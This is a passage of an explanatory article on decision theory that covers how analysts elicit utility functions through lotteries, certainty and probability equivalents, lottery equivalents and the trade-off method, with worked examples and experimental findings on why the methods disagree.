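# Eliciting people's utilities and building a utility function from their judgements

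## What a utility function is and what it takes to measure one

A utility function assigns a number to each outcome a person might face so that the numbers match the person's preferences, including preferences between risky options. Decision analysts use utility functions to advise clients, economists use them to predict choices, and health agencies use them to compare treatments. Nobody can observe the numbers directly, so an analyst has to ask the person questions and compute the numbers from the answers. Decision theorists call this elicitation.

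The idea began with gambling. In the seventeenth century Blaise Pascal proposed valuing a gamble by multiplying each prize by its probability and adding up the results. By that rule a sure $100 and a coin flip between $50 and $150 are equally good, yet most people would rather have the sure $100, and they don't seem irrational for it. In 1738 Daniel Bernoulli proposed that people should average the utility of money rather than the money itself, with utility measured by the logarithm of a person's total wealth. The philosopher Lara Buchak points out in *Decision Theory* that this gives everyone the same function and covers only money. Giving each person their own function removes both limits but creates a measurement problem, since it is doubtful that people can find their precise utilities by introspection. In 1944 the mathematician John von Neumann and the economist Oskar Morgenstern solved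 that problem, at least in theory, by showing how to derive the whole function from a person's preferences between pairs of options.

### Preferences, lotteries and expected utility

A preference relation records, for each pair of options, whether the person finds one at least as good as the other. If each is at least as good as the other, the person is indifferent between them.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory* (2015) gives the example of a traveller who prefers a holiday in Cardiff to one in Bangkok, and Bangkok to Amsterdam. Any three numbers in the right order describe that ranking, such as 1, 2 and 3 for Amsterdam, Bangkok and Cardiff, or 1, 2 and 300. Neither set shows whether Bangkok is nearly as good as Cardiff or barely better than Amsterdam. To find out, the analyst offers a lottery, meaning an option that yields stated outcomes with stated probabilities.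 This one yields Cardiff with some probability and Amsterdam otherwise, and the analyst varies the probability until the traveller finds the lottery and a sure trip to Bangkok equally good. If that happens when the chance of Cardiff is 3/4, Bangkok's utility is 0.75 on a scale where Amsterdam is 0 and Cardiff is 1.

The calculation behind this is expected utility. If a lottery L yields outcomes x₁, x₂ and so on with probabilities p₁, p₂ and so on, then

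EU(L) = p₁u(x₁) + p₂u(x₂) + …

The traveller's lottery has an expected utility of 3/4 × 1 + 1/4 × 0 = 0.75, the same as Bangkok. We can use the same utilities to compare options the traveller has never considered. A coin flip between Bangkok and Amsterdam has an expected utility of 0.375, and a 40% chance of Cardiff with Amsterdam otherwise has 0.4, so the traveller should prefer the second gamble.

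### The four axioms and the theorem

Why should anyone rank lotteries by this particular average? Von Neumann and Morgenstern did not assume that people do. They derived it from four conditions on preferences, known as axioms:

- *Completeness*: of any two options, the person either prefers one or finds them equally good.
- *Transitivity*: if B is at least as good as A, and C at least as good as B, then C is at least as good as A.
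- *Continuity*: if B falls between A and C in the ranking, some lottery between A and C is exactly as good as B.
- *Independence*: if B is at least as good as A, it stays so when a lottery replaces both, with the same probability, by the same third thing.

By the theorem, a person's preferences over lotteries satisfy all four axioms if and only if there is a utility function whose expected value ranks the lotteries exactly as the person does. (The theorem also treats a lottery whose prizes are themselves lotteries as equivalent to the simple lottery with the same overall probabilities.)

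The theorem holds in both directions, so if someone's preferences break an axiom, no assignment of numbers fits all of them. A computer will still return numbers.

Transitivity is probably the easiest to defend. Someone who finds B at least as good as A and C at least as good as B, but prefers A to C, should be willing to trade A for B, B for C, and then C plus a little money for A, ending up with what they started with but less money. Continuity is more plausible than it first looks. Many people say that no chance of death, however small, would be worth $10, but the same people would cross a street to pick up a $10 note, which carries a small risk of death. Completeness and independence are harder to defend. People may not know how to compare very different outcomes, and many reject independence in well-known choice problems without feeling that they have made a mistake. Later sections return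 to both.

The theorem does not fix the zero or the unit of the scale. In the holiday example the analyst chose 0 for Amsterdam and 1 for Cardiff, but 1 and 5 would have worked as well. Bangkok, three quarters of the way up, would then get 4. Every new number is four times the old one plus one, and every comparison between lotteries stays the same. For example, the coin flip between Bangkok and Amsterdam now scores 2.5, still below the 2.6 for the 40% chance of Cardiff. Multiplying a utility function by any positive constant and adding any constant gives an equally correct function. Celsius and Fahrenheit differ in the same way. "Cardiff is a third better than Bangkok" therefore has no meaning, since the ratio changes with the scale, but "the step from Amsterdam to Bangkok is three times the step from Bangkok to Cardiff" holds on every permitted scale.

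There is a separate dispute about what the numbers stand for. Buchak distinguishes the view that preferences merely reveal a person's utilities from the view that preferences define them. She also distinguishes the view that utility is something psychologically real, such as strength of desire, from the view that it is only a convenient summary of preferences. This matters in practice because perfectly consistent answers can still misstate utility if it is a real quantity in the mind, whereas consistent preferences can't misstate it if it is only a summary of them.

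### Rankings, value functions and utility functions

Three kinds of number go by the name of utility, and much confusion comes from using one where another belongs.

An ordinal ranking only gives the order of outcomes. That is enough to choose among outcomes that are certain, but not to compare gambles by their averages. Suppose one coin flip gives outcome 2 or 4, and another gives outcome 0 or 5. The averages are 3 and 2.5, which favours the first flip. If the top outcome is renumbered from 5 to 10, the order stays the same, but the averages become 3 and 5, which favours the second.

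A value function also expresses strength of preference between outcomes that are certain. *On (Measurable) Multiattribute Value Functions* (Smith and Dyer, 2021) gives the example of a new doctor weighing university posts in five cities. She rates San Francisco at 100, Boston at 60, Los Angeles at 40, Chicago at 15 and Ann Arbor at 0. Moving from Ann Arbor to Boston (60 points) is therefore a bigger improvement for her than moving from Boston to San Francisco (40 points). Squaring the numbers would preserve her ranking of the cities but reverse that comparison, so the squared numbers would not be a valid value function for her. For an outcome that varies continuously, such as income, the analyst can ask which level is halfway in value between the two ends of the range, then do the same for each half, and so on until the curve has enough points.

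Many economists have distrusted these questions because they involve no lottery. A judgement that one improvement is bigger than another doesn't correspond to any choice a person could make or even imagine making. Mark Machina, an economist who works on risk, wrote that if he were asked such a question, he would ask what it meant. Smith and Dyer take the objection seriously, but Dyer reports that in his experience people are quite willing to compare improvements. Putting a dollar value on the difference can give the comparison a concrete meaning. If the doctor is indifferent between $100,000 a year in Los Angeles and $120,000 in Ann Arbor, after allowing for living costs, then Los Angeles is worth $20,000 a year to her. This works neatly only if the sum stays the same whatever her salary, and for many people it probably wouldn't. Dyer and Sarin accept that if only a rank order is needed,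 plain preference is enough and there is no need to measure its strength.

A utility function, in the strict sense, is derived from choices between lotteries. It can differ from the same person's value function for the same outcomes. The doctor who rated Boston 60 need not accept a 60% chance of San Francisco and a 40% chance of Ann Arbor in its place. If she dislikes risk, she might hold out for an 80% chance of San Francisco, which would put Boston at 80 on her utility scale but still at 60 on her value scale.

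Some founders of the theory warned against mixing the two. Quiggin (2002), in *Expected utility*, recalls that Leonard Savage, who extended the theorem to cases without stated probabilities, cautioned against reading von Neumann–Morgenstern utility as utility in riskless situations, and that Kenneth Arrow called measurable utility under certainty "a meaningless concept". However, *Strength of Preference and Risky Choice* sets out conditions under which a utility function can also measure strength of preference. The key condition applies when the options differ only in what the person gets in one state of the world, say if it rains. The size of the improvement from one option to another must then not depend on what the person would get in the other states.

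*Empirical and theoretical relationships between value and utility functions* reports that value and utility functions differ in people's behaviour as well as in theory. In an experiment covering 29 cases, the two functions coincided in only three. Twenty-nine cases is a small sample, but the result is reason to be wary of averaging ratings from a 0 to 100 scale over probabilities as if they were utilities.

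### The proof as a recipe

Von Neumann and Morgenstern's theorem has a proof that builds the utility function, so it doubles as a set of instructions:

1. List all the outcomes.
2. Sort them from worst to best, and give the worst a utility of 0 and the best a utility of 1.
3. For each outcome in between, find the probability at which the person is indifferent between that outcome for sure and a lottery that yields the best outcome with that probability and the worst otherwise. That probability is the utility.

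Continuity guarantees that the matching probability exists. Independence then lets the analyst replace any prize in any lottery with its matching best-or-worst lottery. In the holiday example, a coin flip between Bangkok and Amsterdam becomes a coin flip between a 3/4 chance of Cardiff (otherwise Amsterdam) and Amsterdam, which is a 3/8 chance of Cardiff. Every lottery reduces to a single chance of the best outcome, and that chance is its expected utility. Preferring higher expected utility therefore means preferring a higher chance of the best outcome.

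As a procedure for use on an actual person, the recipe fails at every step.

Measuring a utility function starts with listing the possible outcomes. Each outcome has to include everything the person cares about, so "Cardiff" must be split into Cardiff in the rain or in the sun, alone or with friends, before or after losing a job. Ten such yes-or-no features make 1,024 outcomes. The person will also fail to think of some outcomes, possibly including the best or the worst, which set the ends of the scale.

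Sorting a large set of outcomes takes many comparisons. A thousand outcomes can be ordered in 1,000! ways (1,000 × 999 × 998 and so on down to 1), and in the worst case each comparison rules out at most half of the orders still possible. Guaranteeing a complete sort therefore takes at least the base-2 logarithm of 1,000!, or about 8,500 comparisons. At ten seconds each, that is almost 24 hours of continuous answering.

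All those answers also have to be right, because an efficient sort keeps the number of questions low by never repeating one and by inferring the remaining comparisons from transitivity. Suppose the analyst has 999 outcomes in order and wants to place the last one. The first question compares it with the outcome in the middle of the list. If it belongs near the bottom but the person mistakenly says it is better than the middle one, every later question concerns the upper half. Even if the person answers all of those correctly, the outcome will end up nearly 500 places too high. An outcome misplaced earlier in the sort would also serve as a benchmark for placing others. A respondent who errs once in a hundred answers will make about 85 errors over the whole sort. Statistical methods that allow for errors, described in a later section, can handle this but require more questions.

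Once the best and worst outcomes are known, the matching probabilities of the others also put them in order, so most of the sorting is unnecessary. But the ranking then depends entirely on the matching probabilities, which are the hardest thing to get. Finding one to within one percentage point would take seven choices between the sure outcome and a lottery, each halving the remaining range, so 998 outcomes would take about 7,000 choices. People's preferences also aren't that precise. The traveller may be certain that a 50% chance of Cardiff is too little to give up Bangkok for and that 95% is plenty, but have no settled opinion between 70% and 80%. If pressed for a figure, the traveller will give one, and may well give a different one next week.

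In practice, analysts ask for a modest number of utilities and fill in the rest by making assumptions about the function's shape. How much error they can tolerate depends on how they will use the function.

### Advice, prediction and welfare

An adviser wants a utility function that the client will stand by. If the client's answers conflict, the adviser can point this out and ask again, and the revised answers count as better. The utilities need only be precise enough to settle the decision at hand. If Bangkok's utility is between 0.7 and 0.8 and the alternative is a gamble with equal chances of Cardiff and Amsterdam, that range is narrow enough to choose, so the interview can stop.

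Even correctly recorded answers need different treatment depending on whether the goal is to predict a person's choices or to advise them. Suppose someone treats a 1% chance as though it were 5% and buys lottery tickets as a result. A forecaster has to keep this overweighting in the model, even if the person would reject it on reflection, because correcting it would make the forecast of ticket sales too low. An adviser has to correct it to avoid recommending the tickets. A model that forecasts very well may therefore be a poor guide to what the person ought to do.

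Measuring welfare for public policy is the most demanding use of utilities, because it usually involves adding them up across people. Random errors in individual answers do less harm here, since they tend to cancel out in a large sample, but a bias shared by all respondents does not. Better questions also cannot establish how one person's utilities compare with another's. For example, a second traveller might rank the three cities the same way but put Bangkok at 0.5. If there is one trip to Cardiff and one to Bangkok to hand out, sending the second traveller to Cardiff gives a total of 0.75 + 1 = 1.75, while sending the first there gives 1 + 0.5 = 1.5. But the zero and unit of each scale were free choices. Multiplying the first traveller's numbers by ten, which the theorem permits, changes the totals to 8.5 and 10.5, so the first traveller should now go to Cardiff. Neither person's preferences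 determine which scaling is right. In the words of the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Cardiff may be a dream come true for one of them and the best of a bad lot for the other. Any policy that sums utilities therefore depends on an additional assumption about how to compare people.

The economist John Harsanyi nonetheless built a theory of social welfare on von Neumann–Morgenstern utility in two papers of 1953 and 1955. Mongin and Pivato (2018) describe the papers' common idea in *Social evaluation under risk and uncertainty*. Amartya Sen challenged Harsanyi on whether such utility measures a person's welfare at all, and the question has been disputed ever since. Dietrich (2025) argues in *Welfare vs. Utility* that it combines how well off an outcome makes someone with how that person feels about risks to their welfare. A traveller might answer 3/4 for Bangkok because Bangkok is three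 quarters of the way up in welfare, or because it is only halfway up and the traveller hates gambling. Advice about which gambles to take can use the same number in both cases. But an agency that wants to know how much good a trip to Bangkok would do needs to tell the cases apart, and it can't do that from the answer of 3/4 alone.

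## Measuring utility through choices between gambles

In von Neumann and Morgenstern's recipe, the analyst keeps the outcomes fixed and varies a probability until the respondent is indifferent. An analyst can also keep the probability fixed and vary an outcome, or replace the sure outcome with a second lottery. In each case, the analyst presents two options, fixes every number except one, and looks for the value of that number that makes the respondent indifferent between them. Farquhar (1982), in *Utility Assessment Methods*, describes about two dozen procedures of this sort. The notation (x, p; z) means a lottery that yields x with probability p and z otherwise.

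The three most common ways of eliciting utilities are direct rating, certainty equivalents and probability equivalents, according to *Eliciting von Neumann-Morgenstern Utilities When Probabilities are Distorted or Unknown* (Wakker and Deneffe, 1996). Researchers later developed lottery equivalents and the trade-off method to try to avoid some of the faults of these three methods. The examples below use an invented respondent, Maya, and sums of money from £0, which has a utility of 0 for her, to £1,000, which has a utility of 1.

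### Direct rating

The analyst fixes a scale, say 0 for the worst outcome and 100 for the best, and asks the respondent to place every other outcome on it. This takes one question per outcome and no gambles. The only equation available for turning the ratings into utilities is u(x) = rating ÷ 100.

Expected utility theory doesn't justify treating ratings as utilities. Its four axioms restrict how a person chooses between options, not how she rates them. Wakker and Deneffe point out that the ratings of someone who satisfies all four could be any increasing transformation of her utilities. Suppose Maya rates £400 at 71, although its utility to her is 0.5. An analyst who takes its utility to be 0.71 will predict that she prefers a sure £400 to a 60% chance of £1,000, but she prefers the gamble.

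An analyst who uses ratings as utilities has to assume that the respondent's strength of preference and her attitude to gambles follow the same curve. This was rarely true in the experiment described earlier.

Ratings are still quick to collect and easy to understand, so they make a good warm-up. In *A Spanish value set for the SF-6D based on the SF-12 v1* (Martínez-Pérez, Abellán-Perpiñán and colleagues, 2024), 1,020 people in Spain rated five health states on a scale, then valued the same states using lotteries, which provided the utilities.

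### Certainty equivalents

Here the analyst fixes a lottery and varies a sure outcome. The sure outcome that the respondent finds exactly as good as the lottery is its certainty equivalent, or CE. For the lottery (x, p; z), indifference gives

u(CE) = p·u(x) + (1 − p)·u(z)

*Defining Utility as a Measure of Preference Under Uncertainty*, a paper on finding the right dose in cancer trials, suggests, for example, asking a clinician what guaranteed level of efficacy would be as good as a 50–50 lottery between a treatment with 40% efficacy and one with 60%. An answer below 50% indicates risk aversion.

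In the basic version, every lottery has the best outcome and the worst outcome as its prizes, so the right-hand side of the equation is just p. The analyst can find the sums with utilities of 0.25, 0.5 and 0.75 by asking three questions, one with each of those probabilities.

Many analysts prefer the bisection version, in which every lottery is a coin flip. Maya's interview goes like this:

1. A coin flip between £0 and £1,000 is as good to her as a sure £400. So u(400) = ½ × 0 + ½ × 1 = 0.5.
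2. A coin flip between £0 and £400 is as good as a sure £170. So u(170) = ½ × 0 + ½ × 0.5 = 0.25.
3. A coin flip between £400 and £1,000 is as good as a sure £650. So u(650) = ½ × 0.5 + ½ × 1 = 0.75.

Each answer is below the average payout of its coin flip (£500, £200 and £700), so Maya is risk averse and her utility curve flattens as the sums grow. Four more questions would split the curve into eighths. Another question can be used to check whether her answers are consistent. A coin flip between £170 and £650 has an expected utility of 0.5, so she should value it at £400.

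An analyst who assumes a shape for the curve can use even fewer answers. Suppose the curve is a power function, u(x) = (x/1,000)ᵃ. Maya's first answer means that 0.4ᵃ = 0.5, so a is about 0.76. The function then predicts about £160 and £684 for her next two answers, close to the £170 and £650 she gave. One answer is enough only if the assumed shape is about right.

Both versions assume that Maya maximises expected utility and takes the stated probabilities at face value. They also require an outcome that varies smoothly, such as money. With a list of six job offers, there may be no sure outcome that matches the lottery. *Debiasing or regularisation?*, a paper on the idea of a "true preference", applies certainty equivalents to health by first assuming a continuous set of health states for respondents to choose from.

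Another drawback of bisection is that a mistake in an early answer carries over into later ones. If Maya had answered £450 to the first question, the analyst would have used £450 in the second and third questions. The basic version avoids this problem, but it asks about probabilities less familiar than a coin flip.

### Probability equivalents

To find a probability equivalent, the analyst fixes three outcomes and varies the probability. For a sure outcome y that lies between x and z, indifference between y and (x, p; z) gives

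u(y) = p·u(x) + (1 − p)·u(z)

When the prizes are the best and worst outcomes, u(y) equals p. The traveller's utility of 0.75 for Bangkok in the previous section came from this question, which health researchers call the standard gamble.

The probability-equivalent method takes one question per utility, as the basic certainty-equivalent method does. The respondent adjusts a probability, so the outcomes don't have to vary smoothly, and the method works for cities, jobs or illnesses. No answer feeds into a later question, so the analyst can shuffle the order. However, many people find it hard to answer with a probability.

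Judging the probabilities gets harder when the prizes are far apart, because outcomes near the top or bottom of the scale then call for probabilities near 1 or 0. Farquhar describes a remedy by the statisticians Novick and Lindley, who used neighbouring outcomes as prizes. The analyst would ask what probability p of winning £650, rather than £170, makes the gamble as good as a certain £400, which gives u(400) = p·u(650) + (1 − p)·u(170). Similar questions about £170 and £650 would give three equations in three unknowns, u(170), u(400) and u(650). The probabilities stay in the middle of the range, where small errors in them distort the utilities less.

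Now suppose the analyst asks Maya a probability-equivalent question about £400, with £0 and £1,000 as the prizes. She says a 60% chance of £1,000 would be exactly as good as £400 for sure, so u(400) = 0.6.

But her first certainty equivalent gave u(400) = 0.5. That answer makes £400 as good as a 50% chance of £1,000, while this one makes it as good as a 60% chance. If both were true, a 50% chance and a 60% chance of £1,000 would be equally good to her, which she would surely deny. No utility function fits both answers. Real respondents also contradict themselves in this way, and Hershey and Schoemaker (1985, *Probability Versus Certainty Equivalence Methods in Utility Measurement*) and others found that the two methods disagree systematically. The next section covers the reasons.

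### Lottery equivalents

One suspect is the sure outcome itself, because people seem to give certainty extra weight. McCord and de Neufville (1986), in *Lottery Equivalents*, therefore proposed comparing lotteries only with other lotteries. The analyst fixes a lottery that yields the outcome of interest, x, with probability q and the worst outcome otherwise. The other lottery yields the best outcome, M, with probability p and the worst otherwise, and the analyst varies p. With the worst outcome at 0, indifference gives

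p·u(M) = q·u(x), so u(x) = p/q

For example, the analyst might offer Maya a 50% chance of £400 and ask what chance of £1,000 would be as good. If she says 27%, then u(400) = 0.27/0.5 = 0.54. Each utility takes one question and is calculated without using her other answers.

The method still assumes that people maximize expected utility and take probabilities at face value. Suppose Maya treats 27% as though it were 30%, and 50% as though it were 45%. The utility that guides her choice is then 0.30/0.45, or about 0.67, but the analyst will calculate 0.27/0.50, or 0.54. Comparing two lotteries removes the extra appeal of certain outcomes but not this distortion, which decision theorists call probability weighting.

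Martínez-Pérez and colleagues used a variant in their Spanish survey. In one lottery, the respondent had equal chances of full health and the health state being valued, h. In the other, they had full health with probability p and otherwise died. If full health has a utility of 1 and death a utility of 0, a respondent is indifferent between the lotteries when p = ½ + ½·u(h), so u(h) = 2p − 1. An answer of p = 0.8 gives the state a utility of 0.6, the median in the study.

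The variant can also handle states that a respondent considers worse than death, for which p is below one half and the utility is negative. A standard gamble between full health and death has no indifference point in that case, because the respondent would prefer even certain death to h.

### The trade-off method

Wakker and Deneffe's own proposal was to stop using the probability in the calculation at all. In a trade-off question, both options are lotteries and both have the same probability p. The analyst also fixes two reference outcomes, r and R, with R the better one, and an outcome x. The respondent then says how large X must be for these two lotteries to be equally good:

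(X, p; r) and (x, p; R)

If things turn out one way, the first lottery gives her more (X instead of x). If they turn out the other way, it gives her less (r instead of R). She is saying how much extra in the first case would make up for the loss in the second. Under expected utility, indifference means that

p·u(X) + (1 − p)·u(r) = p·u(x) + (1 − p)·u(R)

Moving the terms around gives

p·[u(X) − u(x)] = (1 − p)·[u(R) − u(r)]

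A single answer of this kind isn't enough, because the right-hand side contains unknown utilities. So the analyst asks a second question with the same p, r and R but a different starting outcome, y, and the respondent names a matching outcome Y:

p·[u(Y) − u(y)] = (1 − p)·[u(R) − u(r)]

The right-hand sides are identical, so the left-hand sides must be equal:

p·[u(X) − u(x)] = p·[u(Y) − u(y)]

As long as p isn't zero, it cancels:

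**u(X) − u(x) = u(Y) − u(y)**

The step from x to X is worth exactly as much to her as the step from y to Y.

To build a whole curve, the analyst uses each answer as the starting outcome of the next question. Starting from x₀, the respondent names x₁, x₂ and so on, with equal steps in utility between them. If x₀ has a utility of 0 and the last outcome, xₙ, has a utility of 1, then the j-th outcome has a utility of j/n. This method needs one more question than the others to find the same number of utilities, because the analyst can no longer treat the probability as known.

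Since p cancels, nobody needs to know it. The lotteries can depend on an ordinary event, such as whether an operation succeeds, and the respondent can hold any opinion about how likely it is. The analyst could even say that X will "probably" happen and that r will happen otherwise. People can understand "probably" differently, as long as each person understands it the same way from one question to the next.

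In Maya's sequence, option A pays £0 if a certain share index rises tomorrow and £1,600 if it doesn't. Option B pays £1,200 if the index doesn't rise, and the analyst asks how much B would have to pay if the index rises for the two options to be equally good. Maya says £180. The analyst then changes the £0 in option A to £180 and asks again. Maya says £410, and her next two answers are £680 and £1,000. So £180, £410, £680 and £1,000 have utilities of 0.25, 0.5, 0.75 and 1. The analyst didn't have to ask her how likely the index is to rise. By interpolation, £400 has a utility of about 0.49, close to the 0.5 from her first certainty equivalent and well below the 0.6 from her probability equivalent.

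Her fourth answer was exactly £1,000 only because the example is invented. In a real interview, the analyst chooses the starting point but can't make the sequence end at a particular amount.

Wakker and Deneffe tried the method on people, using years of life. They asked participants to imagine having one of two diseases, without knowing which, and choosing between two operations. With the worse disease, the common operation gave 5 years of life and the new one gave 2. With the other disease, the common operation gave 6 years, and participants said how many years the new one would have to give for the two operations to be equally good. Most participants asked how likely each disease was. The researchers told them only that about two thirds of patients had the worse one, but that those patients were mostly older, so the chance was probably lower for people their age. The average answers of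 the 41 people in the final analysis were 11.3, 17.0, 23.1 and 31.5 years. The steps grow from 5.3 years (6 to 11.3) to 8.4 years (23.1 to 31.5), which means an extra year was worth less to participants the more years they already had.

The derivation also works when people weight probabilities. If a respondent gives the two cases weights s and t instead of p and 1 − p, s replaces p on both sides of the last equation and cancels. But in the leading theories of probability weighting, the weight of a case depends on whether it brings the better or the worse prize of the lottery, so the order of the prizes has to stay the same throughout. The analyst can ensure this by choosing both reference outcomes above the whole sequence, as in Maya's interview, or both below it. Aydogan and Gao (2020), in *Experience and rationality under risk*, chose them below. They needed each participant's utilities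 to find out how that participant weighted probabilities, so a method that depended on the weights would have been circular.

Trade-off answers also avoid Machina's objection to questions about strength of preference, because the respondent only compares gambles. The analyst still learns that two improvements are equally large in utility.

The method is probably better than the others for respondents who distort probabilities. But two lotteries are harder to compare than a lottery and a sure thing, and participants did find the questions harder at first. Each question also depends on the previous answer, so errors can carry forward, as they can in bisection. Some people take a shortcut and add the same amount every time, which looks the same as a straight utility curve. Wakker and Deneffe found that 16 of 81 people did this. In the certainty-equivalent questions, 20 of them took a different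 shortcut and worked out the average payout. The analyst can check the answers by repeating part of the sequence with different reference outcomes, which should lead to the same steps.

### Asking for a number or offering choices

All four gamble methods need an indifference point, and there are several ways to find one. The quickest is matching, in which the respondent names the number in answer to a single question. But people rarely have to name such numbers in daily life, and some respondents have little idea how to start.

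The analyst can instead offer a series of choices, each of which gives an inequality rather than an equation. If Maya chooses a sure £450 over a coin flip between £0 and £1,000, then u(450) is at least 0.5. If she turns down a sure £350 for the same coin flip, then u(350) is at most 0.5. If each choice halves the remaining range, seven choices are enough to find her certainty equivalent to within £10, and the analyst can stop sooner if the answers already settle the decision at hand.

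Choices work even for respondents who can't name a number. *Adaptation of utility functions to reward distribution in rhesus monkeys* repeatedly offered monkeys a choice between a safe amount of juice and a 50–50 gamble. The researchers fitted a curve to how often each animal took the safe option, and used the amount it chose half the time as the certainty equivalent. They then bisected again, as in Maya's interview.

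A choice list puts a whole series of choices on one page. One option stays the same in every row while the other improves, for example from a sure £50 in the first row to a sure £950 in the last. The row where the respondent switches gives the indifference point to within one step. In the popular list by the economists Holt and Laury, every row offers a safer and a riskier lottery, and the chance of the better prize rises from row to row. Lists are fast, and they show which respondents switch back and forth. These respondents have no single switching point, so the analyst has to ask them again or drop their answers.

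Wakker and Deneffe combined the two approaches by having participants think about choices to arrive at a matching number. In a questionnaire, they told participants to decide which option they preferred for every possible value of the missing number. They then pointed out that participants had probably preferred one option for low values and the other for high values, and asked them to write down the value at which their preference switched.

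### Real and hypothetical stakes

Playing the gambles for real money gives respondents a reason to answer carefully. Zhou and Hey, in *Context matters*, paid participants for one task drawn at random. If the draw picked a lottery, the participant took a numbered disk from a bag of 100 to determine the prize. Paying for one task keeps the cost down and stops earlier winnings from affecting later answers. It also makes sense for someone who satisfies independence to answer each question as though it were the only one, but this isn't guaranteed for someone who violates independence, which is a drawback in an experiment designed to find such people.

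When a matching question asks for a selling price, respondents have a reason to name a high one. One solution is an auction in which they must set a minimum price in advance and can't bargain afterwards. Farquhar cites a proof by Toda and MacCrimmon that, under weak conditions, naming one's true minimum is the best strategy. The Becker–DeGroot–Marschak procedure, which Zhou and Hey also used, works similarly with a randomly drawn offer. The price a respondent names determines only whether she sells, because any sale is made at the offered price. Suppose Maya's true minimum for a lottery is £400. If she names £450 and the offer is £430, she misses a sale she would have liked. If she names £350 and the offer is £370, she has to sell for less than the lottery is worth to her.

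Some experiments present the lottery as a game. *The risk elicitation puzzle revisited* includes a task with 100 boxes. Each box a participant collects is worth €0.50, but one box contains a "bomb" that destroys all the earnings if collected, and the participant finds out where it was only at the end. Collecting k boxes amounts to choosing a lottery with a (100 − k)% chance of €0.50 × k. If utility is a power function of the winnings, x^a, expected utility is highest at k = 100a/(1 + a), so a single decision determines the whole curve. Someone who stops at 50 boxes has a = 1, which is a straight line, and someone who stops at 40 has a = 2/3.

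Real payment has two limits. First, utility is nearly a straight line over small sums, so the stakes have to be large for any curve to show. In Wakker and Deneffe's money experiment, the researchers from Mannheim answered questions that started at 100,000 German marks and ended, on average, at about 709,000. No research budget covers such sums, and an experimenter cannot award years of life. Second, in bisection and the trade-off method, earlier answers determine later prizes. If Maya's trade-off questions were real and she understood the design, she could exaggerate her first answer to make the later lotteries more valuable. For large stakes and for health, analysts mostly have to rely on hypothetical questions and on respondents taking them seriously.

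The question should also make clear what the respondent starts with. Farquhar distinguishes selling a gamble one owns, buying one, choosing between a gamble and money as a gift, and having to choose which of the two to give up. Even a consistent person can name different amounts in the four cases, since someone who owns a valuable gamble is richer than someone who doesn't. Selling and buying prices agree for every gamble only if the utility curve is a straight line or an exponential.

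### Practice questions

Most people have never answered questions like these, so Wakker and Deneffe gave participants two simple choices before the first trade-off question. The first was between a common operation that gives 5 or 6 years and a new one that gives 2 or 20. In the second, the new operation gives 2 or 8. The first choice should be easy, and comparing the two shows participants that their preference depends on the number missing from the trade-off question. The researchers had first shown the gambles as tables, but participants preferred tree diagrams. Farquhar recommends displaying both probabilities, so that "a 60% chance of £1,000" also mentions the 40% chance of nothing.

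Practice doesn't help everyone. Of the 54 people who began the life-years experiment, one said he couldn't answer the questions, three left some blank, and five gave answers implying they preferred a shorter life to a longer one. An analyst working with a single client can go back and explain, but survey researchers usually drop such answers, which leaves a sample of people who are good at this kind of question.

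### Which method to use

The choice depends mainly on what the outcomes are like and how far the analyst trusts the respondent with probabilities.

| Method | Questions for n utilities | Use it when | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct rating | n | A ranking or a warm-up is enough, or time is very short | No theoretical link to choices between gambles |
| Certainty equivalent, basic | n | Outcomes vary smoothly and the respondent is comfortable with probabilities | Compares a gamble with a sure thing |
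| Certainty equivalent, bisection | n | Outcomes vary smoothly and the respondent prefers coin flips | Early errors carry over into later questions |
| Probability equivalent | n | Outcomes are separate items, such as jobs or illnesses | The respondent has to answer with a probability |
| Lottery equivalent | n | Certainty seems to sway the respondent, or some states may be worse than death | Still needs exact probabilities, taken at face value |
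| Trade-off | n + 1 | Probabilities are unknown, or the respondent is likely to distort them | Harder questions, and early errors carry over |

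## Why the gamble methods disagree, and how answers are corrected

Maya's interview produced three different utilities for £400: 0.5 from a certainty equivalent, 0.6 from a probability equivalent and about 0.49 from the trade-off method. Real respondents' answers show similar gaps, which can be large and are too regular to be explained by carelessness. *Resolving Inconsistencies in Utility Measurement Under Risk* (Bleichrodt, Abellan-Perpiñan and colleagues, 2007) cites an experiment in which the utility of one health state ranged from 0.48 to 0.80 depending on the method.

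### What the experiments found

Hershey and Schoemaker, in *Probability Versus Certainty Equivalence Methods in Utility Measurement*, asked each participant for a certainty equivalent and later for a linked probability equivalent, or the other way round. Maya, who had valued a coin flip for £1,000 at £400, would next be asked what chance of winning £1,000 is worth as much to her as a sure £400. The only consistent answer is 50%, whatever the shape of her utility curve and however she distorts probabilities, because both questions compare the same two options. Participants gave inconsistent answers in all four experiments. The size of the discrepancy depended on whether the questions were about gains or losses, and on the participant's initial attitude to risk. Bleichrodt and colleagues summarise the result by saying that probability equivalents gave systematically higher utilities than certainty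 equivalents.

McCord and de Neufville's 1986 study found that a single method, certainty equivalents, gave different utility curves depending on the probability used in the lotteries. Under expected utility, any probability should lead to the same curve.

Wakker and Deneffe compared three methods on the same people. In the life-years experiment, they excluded nine people with unusable answers and four for whom no number of years was large enough to produce indifference in the last trade-off question, which left 41. On average, utilities of 0.25, 0.5 and 0.75 corresponded to 10.1, 15.2 and 21.4 years with certainty equivalents, and to 11.3, 17.0 and 23.1 years with the trade-off method, so participants looked more risk averse with certainty equivalents. All three differences were statistically significant. All three certainty equivalents were lower than the trade-off answers for 19 people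 and higher for six.

The gap was much wider for probability equivalents, which the researchers collected from 20 of the participants. Each person valued the outcomes from their own trade-off sequence, so consistent answers would have been 25%, 50% and 75%, but the averages were 53.5%, 69.8% and 87.5%. Fourteen of the 20 gave answers that were too high on all three questions, and nobody was at or below the consistent answer on all three.

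The methods disagreed less in the money experiment. Participants chose between investments in a foreign country whose returns depended on which of two candidates won an election. The researchers kept 36 of the 42 participants. The trade-off method placed a utility of 0.5 at 47.5% of the way from the lowest to the highest sum, and certainty equivalents placed it at 46.2%. None of the differences between these two methods was significant. Probability equivalents were again too high, averaging 35.8%, 56.3% and 79.3%.

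The trade-off curves for years and for money had almost the same shape, while the other two methods made people look significantly more risk averse about years than about money. An analyst who relied on those two methods and assumed expected utility would have concluded that utility is more curved for years of life than for money. Wakker and Deneffe conclude that people depart further from expected utility when their lives are at stake. However, the samples were small. Everyone also answered the trade-off questions first and the probability-equivalent questions last, so practice or fatigue could account for part of the gap.

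### Probability weighting

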